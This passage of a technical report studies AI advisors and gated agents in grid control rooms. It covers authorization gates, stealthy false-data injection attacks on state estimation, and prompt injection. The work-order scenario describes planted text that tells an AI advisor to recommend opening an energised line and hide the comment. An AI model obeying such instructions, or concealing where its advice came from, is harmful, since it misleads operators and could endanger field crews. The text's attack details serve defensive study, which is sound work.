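|---|---|---|
| Who or what issues the command | The operator | The gate's software |
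| Command credentials | None on the advisor's side | The gate or the control interface behind it |
| Connection into the control network | None | Required |
| If the physics check is wrong | The operator sees bad advice and may reject it | The equipment operates |

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, gives a compact example of a gate. The agent can propose to change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some load or do nothing. The gate applies this rule:

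G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0.

Here x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f(x, a) is the state the network twin predicts after the action, and S is the set of safe states. In a safe state, the grid is still connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and the disconnected load is within set limits. The gate releases the action only if G equals 1. Otherwise it withholds the action, lists the limits the action would break, and refers the case to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

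The twin uses DC power flow, a simplified calculation that covers active power but not voltage levels. If the agent proposes to open one of the two parallel lines from the earlier example, the twin predicts 360 megawatts on the other, which has a limit of 300, and the gate blocks the command. The gate checks only the predicted result, so it blocks the command whether the proposal came from a poor explanation, a software bug or a malicious work order.

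Rafy proves that no released command leads to a state outside S under three assumptions: every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the twin predicts the relevant quantities exactly. An engineer can check the first two by tracing command paths, but the third is never quite true of a real grid.

### What the 14-bus test measured

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small network with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The network lacks usable line ratings, so Rafy assigned them. Rafy ran 500 trials with an attack and 500 without. In the attacked trials, 421 proposals were unsafe. A check of the command's format let all 421 through, a filter for suspicious wording let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through.

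These proposals came from a random source, not a language model. Rafy set the source to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack, so about 420 unsafe proposals out of 500 were expected. That number doesn't measure how often an attacker could mislead a real model. The result of zero unsafe releases is also limited, because the test used one DC model, with the same loads and ratings, both to label each action as safe or unsafe and to decide whether to release it. A correctly programmed gate had to agree with those labels. As Rafy states, the result confirms that the program follows its own rule.

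A second experiment is more useful because the gate's model differed from the simulated grid. The table gives the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate accepted.

| Size of the mismatch | Error in each load measurement, up to this size either way | True line ratings below the gate's figures by this amount |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

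Load errors did less damage because some loads were set too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled out. The rating errors all overstated how much power the lines could safely carry. Suppose each of two parallel lines carries 130 megawatts, and the gate's model rates each at 300 megawatts. Opening one puts 260 megawatts on the other, so the gate releases the command. If the true rating is 20% lower, at 240 megawatts, the remaining line overloads.

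A gate with a safety margin, such as one that allowed only 80% of the rating in its model, would block this command, but it would also block the same command on lines that can carry 300 megawatts. Rafy recommends conservative margins and checks on the age of measurements, and accepts that they will block some safe actions.

The gate also doesn't check for voltage problems, cascading failures or harmful sequences of actions. It tests the state right after an action, not whether the grid could then survive the loss of another line. An agent could therefore use up the grid's spare capacity through a series of openings that each pass the test. Deliberately false data can defeat a gate more thoroughly. Xia found that a gate approved 95% of unsafe requests when it relied on the same measurements as the agent.

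Requiring a checker's approval doesn't make the checker more accurate. In another of Xia's experiments, agents could call a more careful checker whenever they wanted. Haiku called it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. When Xia made the checker's approval compulsory, violations didn't fall, because almost all of them came from unsafe actions that the checker had approved. Compulsory approval did stop all 72 violations by a simple script that never called the checker, but it also blocked every safe action the script proposed.

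### Should an agent ever have gated authority?

Developers of action-taking agents mainly cite speed and coordination as advantages. In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) point out that voltage and overload problems are often connected, so one well-chosen switch operation can solve several at once. They also argue that conventional optimisation can be slow on complex grids and adapts poorly to unforeseen events. In their system, one agent plans a set of actions, a second carries them out on a simulated copy of the grid, and a third checks the result and reverses the changes if they made things worse.

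Grid-Agent solved every test case with the best four of six language models, but only 63% and 44% with the two smallest. Average times ranged from under 6 to more than 16 seconds, whereas the operator in the earlier example takes six minutes to consider and issue a command. Both are fast enough if a line can carry an overload for ten minutes, but the operator is too slow if it can do so for only three.

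The paper's evidence is weaker than its claim of superior performance. Zhang and colleagues compared language models only with one another and left the comparison with standard optimisation programs for future work. They call the system exploratory and not ready for production. One of its most common actions was to add a battery at a chosen point in the grid, which no control room can do in 16 seconds unless the battery is already there. Changes are also easier to reverse in a simulation than in a real grid, where an overloaded line may trip before anyone can close the breaker again, and closing it won't undo the interruption to customers. An agent that Rojas and colleagues built to fix problems after equipment failures had more modest results, repairing 17 of 39 simulated cases.

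The need for speed is a better reason to have an AI advisor propose actions quickly than to let it carry them out. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) describes a model trained to suggest which extra lines to open when a utility has shut off others to prevent wildfires, a situation in which exact optimisation can take too long. The model writes its plan in a fixed format with at most three extra openings, and a program checks that the format is valid and the lines are available. Half of the model's plans failed a full power-flow calculation before training, and a single-digit percentage failed afterwards. Chehade and Zhu treat the output as a candidate plan and not as "an unverified controller". An operator could see several checked candidates within seconds and still make the decision.

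An agent can't help in the fastest emergencies, because protective relays trip breakers long before a language model can finish an answer. For events that take a few minutes, engineers can often program and test a fixed automatic response in advance, with no language model involved. *Assured autonomy* (2025) similarly argues that faster grid control needs deterministic, certifiable decision rules with built-in monitoring and fallback. An agent could help most in the remaining emergencies, which are too fast for an operator and too unusual for a fixed response. But the network model is also most likely to be out of date in these cases, because equipment has failed or somebody has changed a rating. The mismatch results show how an outdated model affects a gate.

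The best argument for gated authority is that human approval may be a weak check. Rafy warns that repeated suggestions can create automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's advice without enough thought. A tired operator who approves everything adds delay and little protection, whereas a gate applies the same test to every action. If operators accepted more than 30% of unsafe advice, even a gate with badly wrong ratings might do better. None of these studies measured how often operators would accept the same unsafe actions, so we don't yet know which check is stronger.

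A utility can use both checks by putting the gate in front of the advisor's screen, so that the operator reviews only actions that passed the physics test. The gate then needs no command credentials and no connection into the control network, whereas with gated authority, an intruder who took over the gate could operate breakers directly.

For the invented control centre, the extra minutes don't justify that risk. The utility could test this judgement by counting its past emergencies in which a correct action would have prevented harm if taken within 30 seconds but not if taken after six minutes. If there were many, it could replay them in a simulator with both operators and a gated agent, using a full power-flow model and deliberately wrong ratings. Any later trial on live equipment should leave the advisor without authority and use a separate system with its own risk assessment, starting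 with actions whose worst outcome is minor, such as restarting a communication link.

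## Detecting false measurements before they shape advice

The broker limits only what the advisor requests, so it does not stop a false measurement from arriving through the approved feed. Control centres already run a check for bad readings, called bad-data detection, during state estimation.

### How the residual test works

State estimation starts from an equation that connects the readings to the condition of the grid:

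z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m measurements, and x is the list of n state variables, the smallest set of numbers from which all the flows can be calculated. H is a table with one row for each measurement, which engineers calculate from the map of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. Hx is what perfect meters would read if the grid were in state x, and e is the list of meter errors. This is the simplified DC version, and the AC version replaces Hx with a nonlinear function, h(x).

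Because of the errors, usually no x fits every reading exactly. The estimator picks the x that makes this sum smallest:

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − (Hx)ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

The solution is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W is a diagonal matrix of the values 1/σᵢ² and σᵢ is the standard deviation of meter i's error. More precise meters therefore count for more. The residuals are the differences z − Hx̂.

If the meters are sound and their errors follow a normal distribution, J(x̂) follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the number of spare measurements. The utility sets a threshold that sound readings would exceed, for example, 1% of the time, and the software raises an alarm when J(x̂) exceeds it. At one run a minute, a 1% rate produces about 14 false alarms a day.

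In a small example, three identical lines connect three buses in a triangle. Power flows from bus 1 to bus 3 both directly and through bus 2. Because the lines are identical, the flows obey f13 = f12 + f23. The true flows are f12 = 200 MW, f13 = 500 MW and f23 = 300 MW. Line 1–3 has a limit of 450 MW, so it is overloaded by 50 MW. Each line has a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 10 MW. Any two flows determine the third, so there are two state variables and one of the three measurements is spare.

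Suppose an attacker changes only the f13 reading, from 0.5 to 0.4. The other two readings still add up to 0.5, so the set is inconsistent by 0.1. The best fit spreads this equally, leaving each reading 0.0333 from its estimate:

J = 3 × (0.0333 / 0.01)² = 33.3

The test statistic exceeds 6.63, the 99% threshold for one spare measurement, so the software raises an alarm. But it can't identify the false reading, because all three residuals are the same size. The estimated flow on line 1–3 is 0.433, below the limit. An advisor that reads the estimate without the alarm would report no overload, so the EMS must export its test results along with its estimates.

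The total, J, is also less sensitive to a single false reading in a large grid. With 1,000 spare measurements, J averages about 1,000 and the 99% threshold is about 1,107, so a false reading that adds 33 will usually go unnoticed. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) describes a widely used test that checks each reading separately. It divides each residual by its expected standard deviation and compares the largest result with a threshold. If the result exceeds the threshold, the software typically removes that reading and estimates again.

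### Errors that leave the residuals unchanged

Both tests assume that a false reading disagrees with the others. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can avoid this. Suppose the attacker adds a list of errors, a, to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The estimate then moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residuals are:

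(z + a) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The attack does not change the residuals, because the false readings correspond to a different but physically possible state of the grid and fit the equation as well as the true ones did.

In the triangle, the attacker can lower the readings of f23 and f13 by 0.1 each. The three readings are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, which satisfy f13 = f12 + f23, so J is zero. The estimator puts the flow on line 1–3 at 50 megawatts under the limit when it is 50 megawatts over.

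The proof uses the DC model and assumes that the attacker knows H and can change the chosen readings before the estimator uses them. An attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always construct such an error. In the triangle, that means any two of the three meters. In a large grid, far fewer can be enough if the attacker chooses them well. In simulations of a 300-bus test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually set one chosen state variable to a false value by changing the readings of 10 meters.

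The 2009 paper warned of possible catastrophic effects, but Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in an extended article of the same title, concluded that the attacks posed no immediate threat. H changes whenever a crew takes equipment out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are inside protected substations, and experienced operators might notice something wrong. But an advisor weakens the protection that secrecy gives, because its network twin keeps an up-to-date copy of the grid model on a server outside the control network.

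### Tests on real software and without the grid model

Real estimators use the nonlinear model, so an attack built on the DC model might have failed in practice. Teixeira and colleagues tested this on commercial EMS software with a simulated grid of 14 substations. They tried to falsify the measured flow on a line between two substations, which was nominally 260 megawatts. When they changed only that reading, the software missed errors of up to 20 megawatts but detected and removed the reading once the error exceeded 30. When they changed seven readings at five substations so that the readings were consistent with each other, an error of 150 megawatts caused no bad-data alarm. At 200 megawatts, the estimator failed to find a solution.

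The false data also increased contingency-analysis warnings from 2 to 27 as the error grew to 150 megawatts, even though nothing in the simulated grid had changed. An advisor that explained those warnings and suggested switching to clear them would be responding to problems that didn't exist.

The test conditions favored the attacker. Teixeira and colleagues changed values directly in the software's database and assumed the attacker knew the grid in detail and had access to several substations. They noted that such an attacker could probably do worse things. The attacker could falsify about a third of the measurements undetected by changing only three or four values, though some measurements were fully protected. Adding sensors increased the number of values an attacker had to change but didn't fully protect any measurement that had been vulnerable.

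An attacker may not need the grid model. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, trained a neural network on past measurements and the general form of the AC equations, without the details of the particular grid. On simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses, the network produced sets of false measurements that the standard test could barely distinguish from real ones. With a threshold that 95% of genuine readings should pass, 95.1% of the false sets passed. Tripling the size of the false change lowered the pass rate only to 92.4%.

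A machine-learning detector did slightly worse than the standard test, accepting 96.9% of the false measurement sets. Like the standard test, it looked for readings that were inconsistent with each other, but the false readings were consistent. A utility therefore shouldn't expect to catch false measurements like these by asking the advisor whether the data look normal.

Xiao and Weng trained their network on 1,440 snapshots of each grid. The invented centre's replica database collects that many scans in 96 minutes, although such a short period covers a narrow range of conditions. An intruder who copies the replica can therefore get useful material for an attack without entering the control network, but still needs a way to change the readings.

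The attack is harder when the attacker can change fewer meter readings. In a 14-bus test, as Xiao and Weng reduced that number, the share of sets of false readings that went undetected fell gradually, then sharply. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) explains that false readings must stay consistent with all the readings the attacker can't change, so studies that overlook limits on which readings the attacker can change can overstate the attacker's reach.

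The operator can still have too little information after an attack is detected. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) notes that parts of the grid may become unobservable after detection, meaning that the estimator can no longer calculate their state. The triangle has a milder form of this problem. If the software removes the f13 reading, the two remaining readings will always fit the two state variables perfectly, whatever their values, so a test value of zero no longer shows whether the readings are correct. An advisor should withhold switching advice for any part of the grid in this condition.

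### How the estimator can discard a true reading

An obvious remedy is to add a meter the attacker can't reach. Suppose line 1–3 of the triangle gets a second meter with its own communication channel. The new meter correctly reads 0.5, while the others report the false set of readings. There are now two spare measurements, so the threshold is 9.21. The test value rises from zero to 60, and the software raises an alarm.

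| Readings | Estimated f13 (limit 0.45) | Test value | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values: 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 6.63 |
| Only f13 falsified: 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.433 | 33.3 | 6.63 |
| Consistent false set: 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0 | 6.63 |
| Consistent false set plus an independent f13 of 0.5 | 0.44 | 60 | 9.21 |

The estimate in the last row is still wrong. The estimator treats the new, true reading as one of four and moves the flow only from 0.40 to 0.44, which still hides the overload. The software then removes the reading with the largest normalised residual. That is the true reading, at 7.75 against 5.16 for the false f13, because it is inconsistent with all the others. After the removal, the test value returns to zero.

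A direct comparison avoids this. The independent meter reads 0.5 and the limit is 0.45, so the line is overloaded whatever the estimator calculates.

### When an agent and its gate rely on the same evidence

Xia studied how an authorization gate can approve an agent's unsafe action when both use the same false measurements. Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure. It can also happen in an advisor whose network twin and language model read the same database.

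The tests used the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local distribution grid, with 26 solar plants added. They included 1,654 requests to export more power from plants whose output the operator had capped. Exporting more power raises the voltage, and a request was unsafe if the voltage would end up more than 5% above its nominal value. All the requests were deliberately close to this limit. Xia used a hidden model to represent the real grid and a separate operator's model built from records and noisy measurements. Only the hidden model determined whether a decision was safe.

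In the main attack, the attacker controlled the data that solar plants sent through their suppliers' cloud service. The attacker knew the operator's model but couldn't change the SCADA readings or the customers' electricity meters. Few other measurements overlapped with the solar data, so small changes to the solar data moved the estimate a long way and barely affected the residuals. The chi-square value typically rose by 0.9, but an alarm required a rise of about 30.

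The 95% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from this attack, on an ordinary gate with an AC network twin and bad-data detection. Without the attack, the gate would have rejected 99% of the 147 unsafe requests. Under attack, Xia's improved gate approved only 3.1% of them. It adds two checks to the ordinary gate:

1. It reads the voltage at four customer meters where the twin predicts the largest rise. To each reading it adds the predicted rise, and it rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit.
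2. It releases a quarter or half of the requested power and compares the actual voltage change with the prediction. Xia calls this a bounded probe.

Suppose the falsified estimate puts a voltage at 3.5% above nominal, and the twin predicts a rise of one percentage point. The ordinary gate adds the rise to the estimate and approves the result of 4.5%. If a customer meter reads 4.5% above nominal, the improved gate adds the rise to that reading instead and rejects the result of 5.5%.

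Other uses of extra readings worked less well. Asking the solar plants for their voltages again left the approval rate at 94%, since the attacker could send the same false values. Checking only whether the customer meters agreed with the estimate lowered it to 58%, because a small falsification can fall within a meter's normal error. Xia also added the four customer readings to the state estimator, as in the last row of the triangle table. With both methods tuned for the same rate of wrong rejections, the estimator approved 32% of the unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%.

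The improved gate rejected 22% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary gate. Rejecting that many would seriously hinder daily work, but the rate is inflated because every safe request in the test was within 1% of the voltage limit. Most of the wrongly rejected requests were very close to the limit. With the meter check alone, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those furthest from it.

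The 95% figure shouldn't be applied directly to a transmission control room, because Xia tested one local feeder, and local grids have fewer overlapping measurements than transmission grids. But the test by Teixeira and colleagues on EMS software suggests that the weakness also exists in transmission.

### Attacks adapted to the improved gate

Xia then let the attacker design attacks with full knowledge of each gate's settings. These attacks revealed a flaw that the first tests had missed. The twin used a plant's reported output to calculate how much more the plant could produce. If the attacker falsely reported that a plant was running near full power, the twin predicted almost no rise in output, and the improved gate approved 87% of unsafe requests.

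The fix was to calculate the rise from the caps the operator had set, which the attacker couldn't change. After that, adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests through the improved gate and 78% through the estimator with the extra readings. The improved gate let through only 1.7% of the serious cases, those that would have gone more than half a percent over the limit. These results apply to the attacks in Xia's search, which chose from 18 candidates per case, and a more inventive attacker might do better.

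Mistakes in the records were harder to handle than false data. In some cases, the records assigned a solar plant to the wrong one of the three wires, or phases, that carry the power. The ordinary gate approved 42% of the unsafe requests in these cases, and the improved gate approved 12%. Customer meters help less with these mistakes because the utility looks up the meters' phases in the same faulty records.

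### What the language models did with independent readings

Xia expected language models with no gate behind them to fail in the same way as the ordinary gate, but they did much better. The three Claude models chose to read the customer meters in 89% to 100% of runs. Without the misleading note described earlier, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack caused a violation. A simple program that trusted the estimate executed every unsafe request.

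The models also held back power when the data were sound. They released only 68% to 76% of what would have been safe, mainly because they approved some requests only in part. The simple program behind the improved gate released 96%. When Xia wrote the checking rules into the models' instructions, violations caused by wrong phase records fell for one model and rose for the other two, but the numbers were too small to be conclusive. Applying the improved gate to the models' decisions removed seven violations and added none.

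A utility should therefore give its advisor access to independent readings, since a capable model will often use them well. The broker should still compare the readings every time, because the models' own checks sometimes failed after Xia added the note.

### Comparing the defences

Independent sensors give the best protection in Xia's tests, but a second meter that reports through the same substation controller isn't independent of the first. The second meter needs its own channel, and ideally someone should check its entry in the records on site. For a line to a neighbouring grid, the neighbour's meter at the far end may already meet these conditions. Xia's customer meters take minutes to respond, which is too slow for the advisor's 12-second limit on SCADA values.

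Checking advice to open a breaker requires more independent data than checking advice to raise a solar plant's cap. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 155 megawatts and have a limit of 300. Opening one would put 310 on the other. An attacker makes both lines appear to carry 140, so the twin predicts 280. If only the line that stays in service has an independent meter, the broker adds its reading of 155 to the 140 that the twin expects to move over, gets 295, and passes the action. Xia's repair doesn't work here because the amount that moves over is measured rather than set by the operator. The broker also needs an independent reading on the line that will be opened. With both readings, it gets 310 and withholds the advice.

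In authenticated telemetry, the substation controller uses a secret key to calculate a code for each message, and the control centre checks the code. Teixeira and colleagues noted in 2010 that many measurements travelled over unencrypted channels, where an intruder could change them on the way. Authentication stops this, but it doesn't help if the meter is faulty or the intruder controls the substation controller, because the controller then attaches a valid code to a false value. One controller usually collects all the readings in its substation, so an intruder would have needed only five controllers to send the seven false values in Teixeira and colleagues' test.

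A utility that can't protect every measurement should start with the lines whose overload would do the most harm. In the triangle, protecting f13 alone prevents an undetectable attack from hiding the overload, but an attacker could still raise f12 and lower f23 by the same amount undetected. To rule out every undetectable error, the utility must protect two of the three readings. In general, it must protect at least as many measurements as there are state variables.

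Plausibility limits compare the readings with what could reasonably happen. In the triangle example, the consistent false readings imply that demand at bus 3 has dropped from 800 to 600 megawatts and that a 100-megawatt generator at bus 2 has stopped. A load forecast or the generator's own data would contradict this. These checks take little computation, and the broker can run them on the replica. But an attacker can introduce a change gradually, and small changes may be enough. In Xia's main attack, the largest change to any reported voltage was typically about half a percent.

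Similarly, a wider safety margin rejects more safe requests and still lets some unsafe ones through. Under Xia's main attack, an ordinary gate with a 0.5% margin still approved 71% of unsafe requests, and in normal operation it rejected 51% of safe ones. With a 1% margin, it approved 22% of the unsafe requests but rejected every safe one.

Bounded probes test whether the grid responds as the model predicts, which helps find wrong records. With wrong phase records, adding the probe to the meter check reduced unsafe approvals from 28% to 12%. Under the main attack, however, a gate that used only the probe still approved 94%. In the triangle, if an operator moves 60 megawatts of generation from bus 1 to bus 2, the model predicts that f13 will fall by 20. The true flow falls from 500 to 480, and the falsified reading falls from 400 to 380. Because the reading changes by the predicted amount,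 the probe doesn't detect that it is 100 megawatts too low.

An advisor must not run a probe itself, because a probe operates equipment and would need a command path. It can suggest one and calculate the expected change, and the operator can issue the command on the ordinary display if the extra step is worth the risk. The language models in Xia's study ran their own probes, and in 7 of 1,027 runs with a probe they pushed the voltage slightly over the limit. A breaker can't open halfway, so a probe before a switching action would have to use something else, such as a small change in generation.

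| Defence | What it is good at | What can get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors, compared directly with the limit | Small, consistent false changes | Errors in records that all the sensors share | New meters and channels, and some rejected safe actions |
| Authenticated telemetry | Changes made on the communication link | A compromised substation controller or a faulty meter | Managing keys and replacing old controllers |
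| Plausibility limits | Large or sudden false changes | Small or gradual ones | False alarms during real disturbances |
| Bounded probe, run by the operator | Wrong grid records | A constant error in the readings | Time, and some risk near a limit |

The invented centre should start with plausibility limits, which need no new equipment, and independent meters on its most heavily loaded lines. For each switching proposal, the broker should withhold the advice if the bad-data test has failed, if the EMS has removed readings near the lines involved, or if the direct comparison shows a difference above a set limit. Where a line has no independent meter, the broker should allow advice only if the predicted flow is far below the line's limit. This follows the fifth requirement, but it means the advisor will give no advice in some situations where operators would like help.

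### Tampering between the estimator and the display

The operator can still see a false value even if all these checks pass. *Generative AI for Cybersecurity of Energy Management Systems* (Zaboli and Hong, 2025) describes three places where an attacker could interfere: the readings before state estimation, the EMS database after it, and the operator display. At the display, an attacker could change a breaker's symbol from closed to open while the calculated values behind it remain correct. The residual test can't detect changes in the database or the display because it runs before the data reaches them.

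The advisor adds more places where an intruder could falsify data. For example, an intruder on the advisor's side of the gateway could change an estimate in the replica from 0.5 to 0.4 without affecting the control network.

Two checks make it harder for an intruder to feed the advisor false data. The source server can sign each batch of data with a key that never leaves the control network, and the broker can reject any batch whose signature doesn't match. The broker can also repeat the state estimation from the raw readings in the replica. If the readings are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the calculation gives 0.5 and exposes the altered estimate. Neither check helps if the intruder controls the broker or the program that draws the advisor's screen. The ordinary operator display will then show a different value from the advisor's screen, unless someone has tampered with that display too.

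False breaker symbols often conflict with other data, as in the earlier example of 58 megawatts flowing through breakers shown as open. A program can catch these by comparing each breaker's displayed position with the flow through it. This check can't detect a false symbol on a line that carries no power, which is the dangerous case for a repair crew.

Zaboli and Hong propose having a generative AI model examine images of the operator display as well as the numbers. Because such models often misjudge where things are on a screen, they add visual markers for breakers, lines and connection points. They tested the method on a 14-bus system. The method could detect a change that appears only in the picture, which a comparison of databases would miss. But the model can misread an image, so a warning should prompt a check, and the absence of a warning shouldn't count as confirmation that the display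 is correct. The software that captures the images mustn't run on the operator's workstation, where it could become a path for sending commands. A camera pointed at the screen would avoid this risk.

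## Handling malicious instructions hidden in text

An attacker who can't change measurements may still be able to change text the advisor reads, such as comments, names and documents. Bad-data detection and independent meters can't check this text. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction. The person asking the question could type it, but indirect injection, which an outsider plants in something the model will read later, is the greater danger for an advisor.

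### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text.

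A language model has no such separation, because the utility's standing instructions, the operator's question and a contractor's comment reach it as one sequence of text. A developer can make an attack less likely to succeed by putting markers around the comment or training the model to give marked text less weight, but the comment can still affect the output. David C argues that this problem may never have a complete fix. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted the same in December 2025.

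David C therefore recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what a deceived model can do. The broker's tool limits are such safeguards. But an advisor mainly gives advice, and a deceived model can write a bad recommendation without using any tools.

Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could repeat false data as fact. For example, a comment that falsely describes a line as out of service contains no instruction.

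### What the advisor reads, and who can write it

Rafy counts equipment descriptions, vendor documents, tickets and alarm annotations among the untrusted text in a control centre. The table lists the text that an advisor in the invented centre might read.

| Text | Who normally writes it | How an outsider could get text into it |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm notes | Operators and maintenance technicians | A stolen login |
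| Equipment names | Engineers who maintain the grid model, and neighbouring utilities for their own equipment | A grid-model file from a compromised neighbour |
| Work orders | Planners, field crews and contractors | A stolen contractor login |
| Procedures | Operations engineers, with a manager's approval | Access to the document server |
| Vendor manuals | The equipment supplier | A compromised supplier or a fake download page |
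| Emails | Anyone who knows the address | Sending an email |
| Earlier logs | Operators and the advisor itself | Any text above that the advisor copied into an answer |

Emails are the easiest source to attack. They are also the easiest to leave out, because none of the advisor's seven functions reads them. An operator can still paste an email into a question, so the broker should treat pasted text as untrusted.

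Logs are usually trusted more than they should be. If the advisor quotes a malicious comment from a work order in an answer and later reads its own log, it will read the comment again even if someone has since corrected the work order. Equipment names are easier to protect because they are short and regular. The broker can reject any name that doesn't fit the utility's naming pattern, which leaves little room for a malicious instruction.

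### One tampered work order

Lines 7 and 8 run in parallel. Each carries 120 megawatts and has a limit of 300. A crew is due to inspect line 7 this afternoon, and the document search covers current work orders.

An intruder uses a contractor's stolen password to add a comment to the crew's work order. In it, the intruder falsely claims that line 7 is already out of service and instructs any software that reads the order to recommend opening line 8 and leave the comment out of its answer. When the operator asks how to prepare line 7 for the inspection, the advisor recommends opening line 8. The network twin predicts 240 megawatts on line 7, well within its limit, so the power-flow check passes.

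The operator opens line 8. The crew tests line 7 for voltage, finds it live and goes home. The attack has wasted an afternoon, but a crew that skipped the test could have died.

| Step | What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intruder edits the approved work order | Only planners can change an approved order |
| 2 | The document search returns the edited text | The planner's digital signature no longer matches |
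| 3 | The model reads the comment | A filter removes it, or markers and training lead the model to disregard it |
| 4 | The model requests a study of opening line 8 | The broker fixed the list of studies before the model read the order |
| 5 | The model drafts advice based on line 7 being out | The broker accepts a line's status only from SCADA, which shows 120 megawatts on line 7 |
| 6 | The operator reads the advice | The screen shows that the claim about line 7 came from a contractor's comment |

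### Markers, training and filters against attackers who adapt

The defences at step 3 are the easiest to buy, and their published results look excellent. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero attack success rates, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks. The team instead designed attacks for each defence, using automated search, models trained to attack, and a contest with more than 500 participants.

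Two of the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* change only the input text. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adapted ones. Of four filters that scan text for injections, three let through more than 90% of adapted attacks and the best let through 71%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a separate study in which attackers got past all eight defences tested.

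Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, when the target was a filter, a score showing how close each attempt came to succeeding. An attacker who edits a work order usually gets no such feedback, but can practise on a private copy if the utility runs a model that anyone can download.

Many successful attacks in the tests resembled ordinary office policy, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged more harmless text. Telling the two apart is even harder in a control room, where switching procedures consist almost entirely of instructions. In Rafy's simulation, a simple filter for suspicious wording missed disguised instructions and those in retrieved procedures. A filter is worth having against careless attackers, and its alerts can reveal an attempt early, but the utility shouldn't count on it to stop a determined attacker.

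### How often attacks succeed on current models

The security company Gray Swan runs a public contest in which people try to plant instructions in what AI models read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. About 3% succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ways to attack the models.

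An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and stayed hidden from the user. In one example, an assistant that was asked for urgent emails marked one about a contract deadline as read and left it out of the summary. The equivalent in a control room would be an alarm summary with one alarm missing, and an operator who saw only the summary would have no reason to suspect the omission.

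The contest gave attackers more information than they would normally have, including the conversation before the injection. It also limited them to one turn, so it didn't measure attacks that build up over several messages.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures on Gray Swan's test. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate set of 129 browser scenarios.

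At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, an attacker who plants 100 independent injections would have an 18% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because the measured success rate within 15 tries was 2.0%, while independent attempts would have given 3.0%. Each attempt on an advisor also requires tampering with a document, which leaves a trace.

The success of hidden instructions depends as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat, citing the system card for the older Claude Opus 4.6, reported that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. None of these tests used alarms or switching procedures, so we can't infer a success rate for a control room from them.

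A utility that runs the advisor on its own premises will often need an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan's late-2026 tracker found such models generally easier to manipulate. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Local hosting is still better for confidentiality, but the utility should ask for prompt-injection test results for the exact model it will run.

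Those results should also be dated, because robustness tests can become outdated. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that its latest models already score near the maximum on commonly used robustness tests, and describes training a model to find new attacks. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its contest through August 2026, which helps keep the attacks current.

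### Language models in a simulated control room

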